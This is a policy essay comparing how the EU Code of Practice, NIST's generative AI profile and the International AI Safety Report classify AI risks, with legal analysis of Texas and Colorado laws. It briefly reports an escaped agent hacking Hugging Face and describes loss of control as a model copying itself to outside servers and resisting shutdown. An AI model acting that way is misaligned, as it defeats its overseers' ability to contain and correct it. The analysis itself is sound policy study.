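| DSA | Risk assessments that include fundamental rights | Only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must do them |
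| DMA | Duties for large "gatekeeper" companies | Not every model developer is a gatekeeper, and the law requires no assessment of fundamental rights |

CDT points out that the third draft required developers to document how they look for bias in their data, but not to share this with the companies that build on their models. Suppose a small firm in Munich builds a tool for screening job applications on another company's model, and the model gives lower scores to applicants who write in a regional dialect. The tool is high-risk under the Act, so the firm has to manage its risks, but it can't retrain the model. It would have to find the fault by itself and then work around it.

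These gaps are real, but the drafters had claimed only that other laws were better suited to addressing fundamental rights risks, not that they covered every case. That claim is plausible for hiring, because the harm happens through the employer's tool and a regulator can measure it there. The claim became weaker in 2026, when the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems.

*Civil society's urgent warning* argues that companies must assess every systemic risk of their models, even if someone else has a legal duty to assess it too. Article 55 indeed contains no exception for risks that another law covers. A developer's legal duty to assess discrimination therefore depends on whether it meets the definition of systemic risk, regardless of what the GDPR covers.

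### The appeal to international approaches

The critics also accused the drafters of departing from the international approaches that Article 56 told them to take into account. CDT called the draft "an outlier at global level", since Recital 110 says that international approaches have identified bias and harm to privacy as risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues pointed to the G7's code of conduct, which tells companies to pay attention to both, and to the OECD's AI principles, which call for safeguards for human rights. They also write that Recital 110 is "intentionally and almost entirely" taken from the G7's text. One of them helped write the Act, so their account confirms what the shared wording of the two documents already suggested.

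The drafters had taken only part of the G7's list, but a duty to take a text into account doesn't require them to copy it. No international text requires companies to assess bias in the same way as biological weapons. CDT also relied on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which calls privacy and environmental risks "systemic". The Report uses that word more broadly than the Act does, so its usage doesn't determine what the word means in the Act. CDT was also wrong to say that the draft omitted environmental risk altogether, because the optional list, which Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote, includes "risk to the environment".

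Neither CDT nor the open letter cited the MIT AI Risk Repository or the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, although both sources cover discrimination and privacy. The letter did cite a list of hazards from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, to show that developers can identify such risks in practice. Like the drafters, the critics relied mostly on texts from governments and international bodies for authority.

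### Complaints from the other side

Some in industry thought the compulsory list was still too long. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to move harmful manipulation to the lists of optional risks or risk factors. It argued that manipulation isn't specific to advanced capabilities, that it depends on how a company builds a model into a product, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. The drafters had similar reasons for making discrimination optional.

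This comparison is awkward for the drafters. They could answer that a more capable model might be far more persuasive, while a biased rejection does an applicant no more harm when it comes from a more advanced model. But that answer depends on the looser reading of "specific" and on a prediction about persuasion, and the dialect study suggests that bias can also grow with model size.

The industry paper also objected that the draft's rules for carrying out assessments went beyond the Act. For example, Recital 114 lets a company choose between internal and external testing, but the draft required outside evaluators. The paper argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and no settled standards for judging them.

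Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download, objected to the list for a different reason. In its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), it argued that the drafters had chosen remote risks because the largest developers already had policies on them. It thought the main danger was careless use on a huge scale, such as AI-written code that causes a worldwide computer failure. Of the six risks then on the list, it considered only cyber offence and discrimination reasonably well grounded in specific models of harm. In the same round of comments, CDT (2024) complained that the drafters had favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over rights risks for which there was already evidence.

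By the third draft, discrimination was no longer on the list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted cyber offence as a risk that developers could measure and reduce, but said the other three lacked an established scientific consensus. It cited a study finding that current language models posed no immediate biological risk, and called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It argued that without agreed tests, a large company could produce results that looked relevant, while a small developer relying on shared public methods could not prove it had been careful. It suggested moving these risks to the optional list at least until the Code's first review.

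An escaped OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face itself in the summer of 2026, which weakened the objection about loss of control. The hazard is no longer hypothetical, but one incident doesn't create an agreed test, so the complaint about measurement still has some merit.

Hugging Face and CDT agreed that the drafters had given too much weight to speculative dangers. CDT wanted to add rights risks to the compulsory list, while Hugging Face mainly wanted to shorten that list by moving three more risks to the optional one. Hugging Face's change would not have addressed rights risks such as those facing job applicants.

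### What the final text changed

Marietje Schaake, who chaired one of the drafting groups, told Meyer in response to the legislators' suggestions that the drafters looked forward to further discussion as they wrote the final version. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, had met the AI Office and expected improvements.

The critics got some of what they wanted. In the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues replaced the optional list with Appendix 1.1, so signatories must at least consider fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and privacy. The drafters also listed capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among the possible sources of systemic risk. In the recitals, they wrote that companies should consider growth in a model's use when identifying risks, which gives some weight to the model's reach.

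But in Appendix 1.2 the drafters kept the condition that had started the dispute, that a risk must be specific to a model's capabilities, as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. Reach and the fact that a risk "increases with model capabilities" are only "contributing" characteristics. This limits what the dialect research can achieve, because a company could reply that prejudice grows with capabilities without being specific to them.

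A company could still include discrimination, because the characteristics only "inform" its decision and the appendix doesn't require it to drop a risk that lacks one of them. If the appendix is unclear, Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to interpret it in good faith, considering the likelihood and severity of the harm as well as the Act's definition. But a company that prefers to leave discrimination out can cite the word "essential".

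The final text therefore answers the objection that companies could ignore rights risks from the start, but not that they could avoid assessing them in depth. *Civil society's urgent warning* had also complained that outside evaluators would examine only the risks that a company had itself identified, which is still largely the case. Industry and Hugging Face also objected unsuccessfully to the list of compulsory risks, and all four remain on it.

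Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the compromise as a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin described it as an attempt to "split the difference" that still left fundamental rights off the compulsory list. The Commission's description was closer to the critics' view. Its press release, quoted by ASIS International, gave "risks to fundamental rights and safety" as examples of the systemic risks that the Act requires developers to assess.

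A developer that did identify discrimination as a systemic risk would have to report it to the AI Office, but the public might not find out, because, as CDT had complained, the third draft made publishing such reports the exception. Companies also had little existing practice to build on. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, only one of the company safety frameworks that the chairs cited in their explainer made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material, and Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination.

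## NIST's twelve generative AI risks and their legal effect

NIST's generative AI profile lists twelve risks, including discrimination, privacy violations and sexual images of children. The EU's drafters removed discrimination from their compulsory list. NIST had more freedom to write a broad list because its profile is voluntary.

A Texas law offers some protection to companies that follow the profile. A Colorado law would have tied a legal duty to the NIST Framework that the profile is based on, but legislators repealed it before it took effect.

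### The twelve risks

The table shortens NIST's definitions. Its last column shows how NIST grouped the risks in a footnote.

| Risk | What it covers | Group in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence | Technical |
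| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, radicalising material, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | Technical |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data | All three groups |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing resources, and the resulting harm to ecosystems | Societal |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform | Technical |
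| Human-AI configuration | People who trust a system too much, avoid it without good reason, treat it as human or become emotionally attached to it | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction, including disinformation campaigns | Misuse |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
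| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of adults made without consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly vetted data, models and software from other suppliers | Technical |

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, but does not estimate either for any of the twelve risks. The list is alphabetical, which is why chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons come first. A company that can address only some of the risks has to decide for itself which to prioritize.

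NIST said that it left out speculative risks from future systems, but it didn't apply this rule strictly. Its section on CBRN weapons opens with the words "In the future". It reports research in which language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offered, and it concedes that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond existing tools. On that evidence, CBRN could have gone the way of loss of control, which isn't on the list at all. (These were assessments of the models of mid-2024, which were much weaker than today's.)

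### Where the twelve came from

Executive Order 14110 is the most likely explanation for this difference. The order let NIST choose the profile's risks, but elsewhere it defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models by three dangers: helping people make CBRN weapons, enabling cyberattacks through the automated discovery of vulnerabilities, and evading human control. The first two have clear counterparts in the profile, whose definition of information security includes "automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities". NIST quoted the order's definition in a footnote but ended the quotation before the list of dangers, so it didn't credit the order as the source of either category.

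The origins of two other categories are better documented. NIST quotes its definition of information integrity from a 2022 White House roadmap for research on the subject, which it credits. The word "confabulation" comes partly from public comments, some of which objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. NIST also cites a 2023 article, *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, which is a plausible source for the replacement. The problem was already well known, so the commenters influenced its name but not NIST's decision to list it.

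The profile has about 100 references, including several research taxonomies. NIST cites a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues in its sections on privacy and intellectual property, and the paper on dangerous capabilities by Shevlane and colleagues in its section on information security. These citations show that NIST's staff knew the research, but each supports a particular point. NIST doesn't credit any research taxonomy as the source of its list of risks.

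The Weidinger taxonomy helps to explain why NIST's list resembles the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues used it as the starting point for the Repository's domain taxonomy, and both lists include privacy, misinformation, overreliance and environmental harm. A shared source is a better explanation for this overlap than copying, since NIST finished its list before the Repository opened.

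The public working group influenced NIST's suggested actions more than its list of risks. NIST wrote the actions mainly around the group's four themes, one of which was content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and who changed it), and tagged each action with the risks it addresses. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, puts the number of actions at over 400, but the profile's tables contain 212. More than 70 of these are tagged for information integrity, because that category includes provenance, while 18 are tagged for confabulation and only 4 for environmental impacts.

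These numbers are a poor measure of how serious NIST considered each risk. They mostly reflect what the working group had time to discuss, and NIST planned to add more risks and actions in later editions.

### The grouping in the footnote

NIST released a draft of the profile at the end of April 2024. NIST (2024) asked for comments by 2 June and promised to publish them, along with the responses to a December 2023 call for information, which would let readers trace individual suggestions into the final text. A commentator quoted in Tech Policy Press's *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) thought this set of NIST drafts would help give people a "shared vocabulary" and were not really meant to solve problems.

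In the April draft, NIST asked whether it should sort the risks into technical risks, misuse by humans, and societal risks. In July, it kept a single list of twelve in the main text but added a footnote presenting the three groups as "one possible way" to categorise the risks. The footnote also gives each group a second name in brackets: malfunction for technical risks, malicious use for misuse, and systemic risks for societal ones. NIST states that it derived this scheme "in part" from the interim International AI Safety Report, published in May while the comment period was still open.

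This meets the strictest standard for uptake, because NIST names its source and cites it for the categories themselves. But NIST had already proposed three groups in April, before the interim Report appeared, so the Report can't be the source of the basic division, and the clearest borrowing is the new names.

Two small inconsistencies in the footnote support this reading, because they suggest that somebody added the Report's terms to an existing grouping without fully revising it. NIST put human-AI configuration in the second group, where it partly fits "misuse by humans" but hardly fits "malicious use", since a doctor who trusts a chatbot too much isn't malicious. The footnote also lists "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", a risk that the final profile calls "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content".

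NIST may also have taken some of the societal group's contents from the interim Report, which discussed the group's three risks (privacy, the environment and intellectual property) under systemic risks. But privacy appears in all three of NIST's groups, which makes the division less useful for assigning each risk to a different team.

Either way, the borrowing in the footnote had no practical effect on the actions NIST suggests. NIST didn't organise them by group, and it told organisations they could categorise the risks however they liked.

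### Confabulation in the four functions

The twelve categories serve as an index to the profile's advice. A company worried about one risk can look for that risk's tag under each of the Framework's functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to summarise patients' records. NIST gives a similar example, in which a false summary leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. The hospital would find three actions tagged for confabulation under the Govern function. The most concrete is to set minimum performance standards and check the system against them before deciding whether to deploy it. Another is to document how the system interacts with its users before they start using it.

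The hospital should use the Map function to work out what could go wrong in its own setting, but none of the 39 Map actions is tagged as confabulation. Two of them are relevant to it: comparing the system's output with known correct answers, and using fact-checking techniques, especially when information comes from several sources. NIST tagged both only as information integrity, the category that also covers disinformation, so a hospital that searched for "confabulation" would miss them.

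Measure has ten tagged actions. The hospital should check the sources and citations in the model's answers before and after deployment. It should also test the system in realistic conditions and avoid drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. NIST lists professional licensing exams among the tests that can mislead in this way, so a model that has passed a medical exam could still summarise records badly.

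The five actions under Manage mainly cover what happens after deployment. The hospital should monitor the system for confabulation, record errors and near misses, and retrain or withdraw a model that performs outside the limits the hospital set at the start.

A hospital that followed this sequence would probably catch many errors, but NIST doesn't suggest how accurate the summaries should be. One hospital could tolerate an error in every hundred summaries and another an error in every ten thousand, and both would be following the advice. NIST also says that some actions won't apply to some organisations, and it lets each organisation decide which ones do. That flexibility suits voluntary guidance, but it causes difficulties when a legislature refers to the profile in a statute.

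### Protection in Texas

Texas did so in 2025. The governor signed the law on 22 June, and it was to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans a short list of practices, most of which depend on intent. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It also prohibits developing or distributing one with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Other bans apply only to government bodies, such as the one on social scoring, in which an authority rates people by behaviour or personal characteristics.

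Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, apart from some follow-up sanctions by licensing agencies. The attorney general must first notify the company in writing and then wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time and documents what it did, the case ends. Otherwise a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't. A continuing violation costs up to $40,000 a day.

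The profile comes in at the next stage, as part of a defence. Section 552.105(e) protects a defendant that "discovers a violation" in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes that a violation has occurred;
- through testing, including adversarial testing;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
- through an internal review, if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile "or another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

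The Act names the profile by its full title, not just the parent Framework. A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who follows a named standard. The Texas clause is narrower, because a company that follows the profile must also have discovered its own violation through an internal review. Companies don't have to use the profile, since they can follow a different framework or qualify in one of the other three ways.

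For example, suppose a team at a tenant-screening software company deliberately builds its product to reject applicants of one religion. If the company's managers discover this through an internal review, they can use the defence provided the company substantially complies with the profile. If they learn of it from a landlord's complaint, they can use the defence without complying with the profile. If the attorney general's investigators discover it first, the managers can't rely on the internal-review clause, even if the company followed NIST's advice carefully.

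The intent requirement further reduces the value of the defence. Most of the harms in the profile are accidents or the work of outsiders. A model that confabulates, leaks personal data or works badly in Spanish doesn't violate the Act unless someone intended it to do something the Act bans. Under the Act, unequal results alone don't prove an intent to discriminate. A company has a separate defence when someone else misuses its system. The clause on the profile matters mostly in the rare case where some of a company's employees intended a violation and others found it.

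The Act also doesn't define "substantially complies", and NIST didn't write the profile as something to comply with. A court could ask whether the company considered all twelve risks, whether it carried out most of the actions relevant to its business, or only whether it dealt with the risk at issue in the case. On the first reading, a company might have to show that it had considered carbon emissions to defend itself against a discrimination claim. The last reading is more sensible, but the Act's wording doesn't settle which one applies.

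### The duty that Colorado repealed

Colorado went further in one respect by writing NIST's work into a legal duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, which help to make important decisions about people. It required anyone who deployed such a system to "implement a risk management policy and program". Both had to be "reasonable considering" the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework that was at least equivalent. The attorney general could designate further frameworks. What was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data.

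*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes a programme consistent with NIST's framework as a way for deployers to demonstrate reasonable care. That is accurate but incomplete, because the original Act also required deployers to have such a programme, except for some with fewer than fifty employees.

The Colorado Act also gave companies a defence if they complied with a designated risk management framework and took steps to discover and correct violations, according to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, points out that the company bore the burden of proof. The Texas defence does not require a company to correct the violations it discovers.

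Under Colorado's rule, an employer that used AI to choose between job applicants and had no risk programme would have broken the law, even if its software had never treated anyone unfairly. Texas offers protection for following NIST but doesn't make it a duty. An employer there that ignores NIST breaks no law and only gives up one possible defence, which it may never need.

| Provision | What it names | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
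|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, defence | The generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | Protects a company that discovers its own violation by internal review | In force |
| Colorado 2024, risk programme | The parent Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Sets a standard for a compulsory programme | Repealed before the duty began |
| Colorado 2024, defence | A framework that the Act or the attorney general designates | Protects a company that also discovers and corrects violations | Repealed before the duties began |

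The Colorado duty would have given the twelve risks little legal force even if it had taken effect. The Act dealt with discrimination, so harmful bias was the only one of the twelve categories that would have been directly relevant. The risk-programme clause also names only the Framework, and the governor signed the Act in May 2024, two months before NIST finished the profile. A lawyer might still have argued that the profile is part of the Framework's guidance, since NIST calls it a "companion resource".

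The duties in Colorado's 2024 Act were due to begin in February 2026, but legislators postponed them until 30 June. On 14 May, the governor signed a law replacing the Act. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the 2024 Act will never take effect.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, focuses more on disclosure and consumers' rights than on risk management. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that it drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination and the duties to manage and assess that risk. The law replaces the old defence with a 60-day period for companies to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them. Both earlier references to outside frameworks are therefore gone.

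Federal pressure contributed to the retreat. *Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, reports that President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025 and singled out Colorado's. xAI sued to have the 2024 Act declared unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the suit. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

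### Lawsuits, contracts and regulators

A voluntary document can also matter in court even if no statute mentions it. In its advisory on the profile, Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that companies that adopt NIST's practices may be able to use them as a defence against claims of negligence, bias or intellectual property infringement.

This is most convincing for negligence. The court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and official guidance is evidence of what careful organisations do. It can also help the plaintiff. If the hospital's model outputs a false allergy and a patient dies, the family's lawyers can point out that a federal agency had described almost exactly this danger in 2024 and suggested ways to look for it. The hospital would then struggle to argue that the error was unforeseeable. The category helps the family's case, though the duty of care comes from negligence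 law, and a judge could reach the same conclusion from medical journals.

The argument is weaker for intellectual property. Under US copyright law, a company can infringe unintentionally and despite taking precautions. Following the profile might reduce the chance of infringement or influence the damages, but it wouldn't excuse the copying.

Contracts can give NIST's suggestions legal force more directly. NIST suggests agreements with suppliers that specify quality, security and provenance standards, and clauses that let a customer evaluate a supplier's processes. If the hospital's contract requires the supplier to test for confabulation, the supplier has to do so, but that obligation comes from the contract and binds only the parties that signed it.

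Government buyers could do the same in their procurement rules, and a large enough buyer could make the profile nearly compulsory for its suppliers. So far, there is little published evidence that governments do this.

Regulators could also use the profile when they examine companies they already supervise. US supervisors have long expected banks to manage the risks of their mathematical models, but Monitaur reports that the guidance SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from model risk management. Monitaur has a commercial interest in this gap because it sells AI governance software to fill it. If its account is right, this guidance gives banks no reason to adopt the profile.

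A company also takes a legal risk if it advertises that it follows the profile but doesn't, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as a deceptive practice. The company's duty in that case is to tell the truth, which it could do by withdrawing the claim.

### Federal revisions

Executive Order 14110, which had led NIST to write the profile, was revoked in January 2025. The profile remained available because NIST had already published it, and voluntary guidance doesn't need a standing order. Texas legislators evidently didn't consider it obsolete, since they named it in their Act five months after the revocation.

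The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a more serious threat to the categories. In it, the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent Framework. The instruction doesn't mention the profile, but these subjects correspond closely to three of the twelve risks: information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias.

It could still affect the profile, because NIST arranged the suggested actions under the Framework's subdivisions. All four actions for environmental impacts, for example, fall under two subdivisions, one on fairness and bias and one on environmental effects and sustainability. If NIST deletes those subdivisions, it will have to move the actions, drop them or leave them under headings that no longer exist.

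A notice on the page for NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) still describes the revised Framework as "in progress". The July 2024 profile remains the version the Texas law refers to.

### What deleting a category would change

If NIST removed confabulation from the profile, the immediate effect would be small, even on the profile's advice. Of the 18 actions tagged with confabulation, 14 also address another risk and would presumably stay. The other four, such as checking the citations in a model's answers, would lose their only category. Hospitals would still have the same duties to their patients. Under the removal test, which is based on whose duties would change if a category were removed, this counts as a change in advice.

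Deleting the information integrity risk would change the document more, because about a third of the actions carry that tag. It would also remove the category under which NIST filed its fact-checking advice for the Map function. The deletion would not change any company's legal duties.

In Texas, a deletion would have a legal effect without a vote in the state legislature, because the Act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. A company that relied on the internal review clause would have to comply with whatever NIST had published last. A shorter list would make the defence slightly easier to get. If NIST made the defence harder by adding loss of control, for instance, a company might have to consider that risk to keep the protection, though it could switch to another recognised framework instead.

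The effect would be oddest for harmful bias, a category that the White House's instructions might cover. Texas would still ban using AI with intent to discriminate, since that ban doesn't depend on NIST. But a company accused of violating the ban could then claim to comply with the profile without having checked its system for bias.

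## The International AI Safety Report's categories and the two meanings of systemic risk

NIST's staff took the names "malicious use", "malfunction" and "systemic risks" from the interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024. Bengio's team has kept these three categories in both later editions but has changed their contents, especially those of "systemic risks". In EU law, the same term means nearly the opposite of what it means in the report.

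### Three categories in three editions

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by how the harm arises. In malicious use, someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for example by cloning a voice to trick a family into sending money. In a malfunction, nobody intends harm but the system fails or behaves unexpectedly, as when a chatbot gives false medical advice. Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment and can occur even if every system works and every user means well. For example, translators could lose work because translation software has become good.

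The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) listed 13 risks in these categories. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) also listed 13, and the February 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues listed eight. The table follows each edition's list of contents.

| Category | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
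| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global AI research divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

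Most of the January 2025 changes were to names. The interim edition also had a section on "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that make several risks worse, such as competition between developers. Much of that material reappeared in 2025 among the obstacles to managing risk.

The 2026 edition made larger changes. It dropped bias from the malfunctions category and removed the sections on five of the six systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues explain that, after "extensive consultation", they narrowed the Report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to focus on questions where the science is most uncertain and to complement broader assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as subjects covered in the 2025 edition but not in the new one.

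The footnote doesn't mention the global research divide or market concentration, which also no longer have their own sections. However, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that the edition reviews the "concentration of power".

The stated reasons explain only some of these choices. Intimate deepfakes would be an odd inclusion if a risk had to arise at the frontier, because Bengio and colleagues report that many of the tools are free or cheap and need no technical skill. Uncertainty doesn't clearly separate the included risks from the excluded ones either. In 2025, Bengio listed scams, sexual deepfakes, biased outputs, unreliability and privacy violations together as harms that were "already well established". A year later, the Report still included scams, deepfakes and unreliability, but no longer bias or privacy.

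The wish to divide the work with other bodies is a better explanation. The Bletchley Declaration linked frontier AI with misuse, control problems and cybersecurity, and treated human rights, fairness and privacy as broader concerns. The 2026 edition mostly follows that division. The UN panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites it together with the International AI Safety Report.

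Dropping a risk was therefore a decision about scope, not a finding that the risk had become smaller. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk doesn't imply that it is likely, severe or in need of a policy response, and presumably omitting one doesn't imply the opposite.

### Where the categories came from

The interim edition predates the MIT AI Risk Repository and the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, so neither was public in time to supply the three categories.

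Two older texts are better candidates. The Bletchley Declaration's pairing of misuse with unintended problems of control roughly matches malicious use and malfunctions. Maham and Küspert (2023), writing for a German think tank, used all three categories in *Governing General Purpose AI* ten months before the interim edition. They sorted the risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks, with three risks in each. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, their systemic risks were the centralisation of power, societal disruption and ideological homogenisation. This is close to the Report's use of the term, but no known citation or drafting record connects the two documents. The resemblance alone does not show borrowing, because dividing harms into deliberate, accidental and social ones is not a very distinctive idea.

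Human autonomy is the only category that might have come from a synthesized taxonomy, because it first got its own section in 2026. It covers people who trust AI too readily, lose the habit of critical thinking or become dependent on AI companions. The Repository has had subdomains for overreliance and for the loss of human agency since August 2024. But NIST had listed excessive trust and emotional attachment a month earlier, under "human-AI configuration". The interim edition had also discussed over-reliance on AI as a possible cause of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define human autonomy in their glossary without crediting anyone. With this many possible sources, the case that the category came from the Repository is weak, although the 2026 edition cites MIT's work.

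The interim edition gave examples of "systemic risks" but didn't define them. The January 2025 edition quotes a definition from a web page inviting applications for research grants, not from a taxonomy. The page belonged to the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body that also ran the Report's secretariat.

### Capabilities in one definition and not in the other

The Report borrows a definition of systemic risks as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models", so it uses the term for risks that capabilities alone don't explain. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

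Loss of control, such as a model copying itself to outside servers and resisting shutdown, fits only one of the two meanings. The EU Code of Practice treats it as a systemic risk because a model needs advanced abilities to do this. The International AI Safety Report classifies it as a malfunction because it could happen with a single model that only its developer uses, so it depends little on widespread deployment.

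Job loss is the reverse case. Employers might replace clerks with a cheap model two years behind the frontier, and the effect on society would come from how many employers did so. Bengio and colleagues count this risk as systemic, but a developer could argue that it isn't systemic under the AI Act because it isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities.

The two meanings overlap. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act states that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and gives disruption of critical sectors as an example. The Report's 2025 edition describes a similar danger in its section on market concentration. If hospitals or banks all relied on a few AI systems, one bug could make many of them fail at once. This is the Report's closest link to finance, where "systemic risk" usually means that one institution's failure spreads to others. The 2026 edition has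 no section on market concentration.

EU law isn't consistent about the term either. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* compares three bodies of regulation and finds that financial regulation has precise technical definitions, the Digital Services Act has an open list of risks but no definition, and the AI Act has a formal definition. The paper argues that the AI Act's definition is so narrow that it causes confusion. It proposes removing the words about impact on the EU market, arguing that democracy and fundamental rights shouldn't have to be measured by market effects. The Act would still differ from the Report after this change, because the condition about capabilities would remain.

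Both full editions of the Report note that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, but neither note describes the Act accurately. In 2025, Bengio wrote that the Act applies the term to models with a high impact on society, judged by criteria such as training computation and the number of users. Those criteria help to decide which models fall under the stricter rules, not which risks a developer has to assess. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Act refers to models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". These words don't appear in the Act's definition, and the note omits the requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities. Someone who reads only the notes will learn that the meanings differ, but not that loss of control is systemic only in the EU's sense and job loss only in the Report's.

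### Six risks in three documents

The next table shows where each document places six risks. Signatories to the Code must assess its "specified" risks but need only consider the risks it gives as examples.

| Risk | International AI Safety Report | EU Code of Practice | NIST generative AI profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Malfunction in all three editions | Specified systemic risk | Not on the list |
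| Cyberattacks | Malicious use in all three editions | Specified systemic risk | Information security |
| Manipulation | Malicious use in all three editions | Specified systemic risk | Mainly information integrity |
| Discrimination | Malfunction in 2024 and 2025; no section in 2026 | Example to consider | Harmful bias or homogenization |
| Privacy | Systemic risk in 2024 and 2025; no section in 2026 | Example to consider | Data privacy |
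| Job loss | Systemic risk in all three editions | Not named; "economic security" is the nearest example | Not on the list |

The Report places the Code's fourth specified risk, CBRN weapons, under malicious use, and covers only biological and chemical weapons. So the Report has never classified any of the Code's four specified systemic risks as systemic.

Researchers also use the term in other ways. Uuk and colleagues call all 13 of their risk categories systemic, including control, discrimination and the environment. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 76 experts on ways to reduce systemic risks, counts harmful bias and discrimination among those risks. Rishi Bommasani, one of its co-authors, was also on the writing team of the interim Report, which classified bias as a malfunction.

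Discrimination doesn't fit the category of malfunctions very well. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) uses system safety engineering to critique the report's 2025 edition, and argues that reliability is related to safety but distinct from it. A hiring model that faithfully reproduces an employer's past decisions is reliable in one sense, since it does what its developers trained it to do. But it may reject qualified women because the employer used to, and an engineer who looked only for failures could miss this.

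### Carrying the word from one document to another

A compliance officer using the 2026 Report to prepare a risk assessment under Article 55 might start with its chapter on systemic risks, which covers labour markets and human autonomy. She could assess both carefully and still miss all four risks that the Code requires her company to assess.

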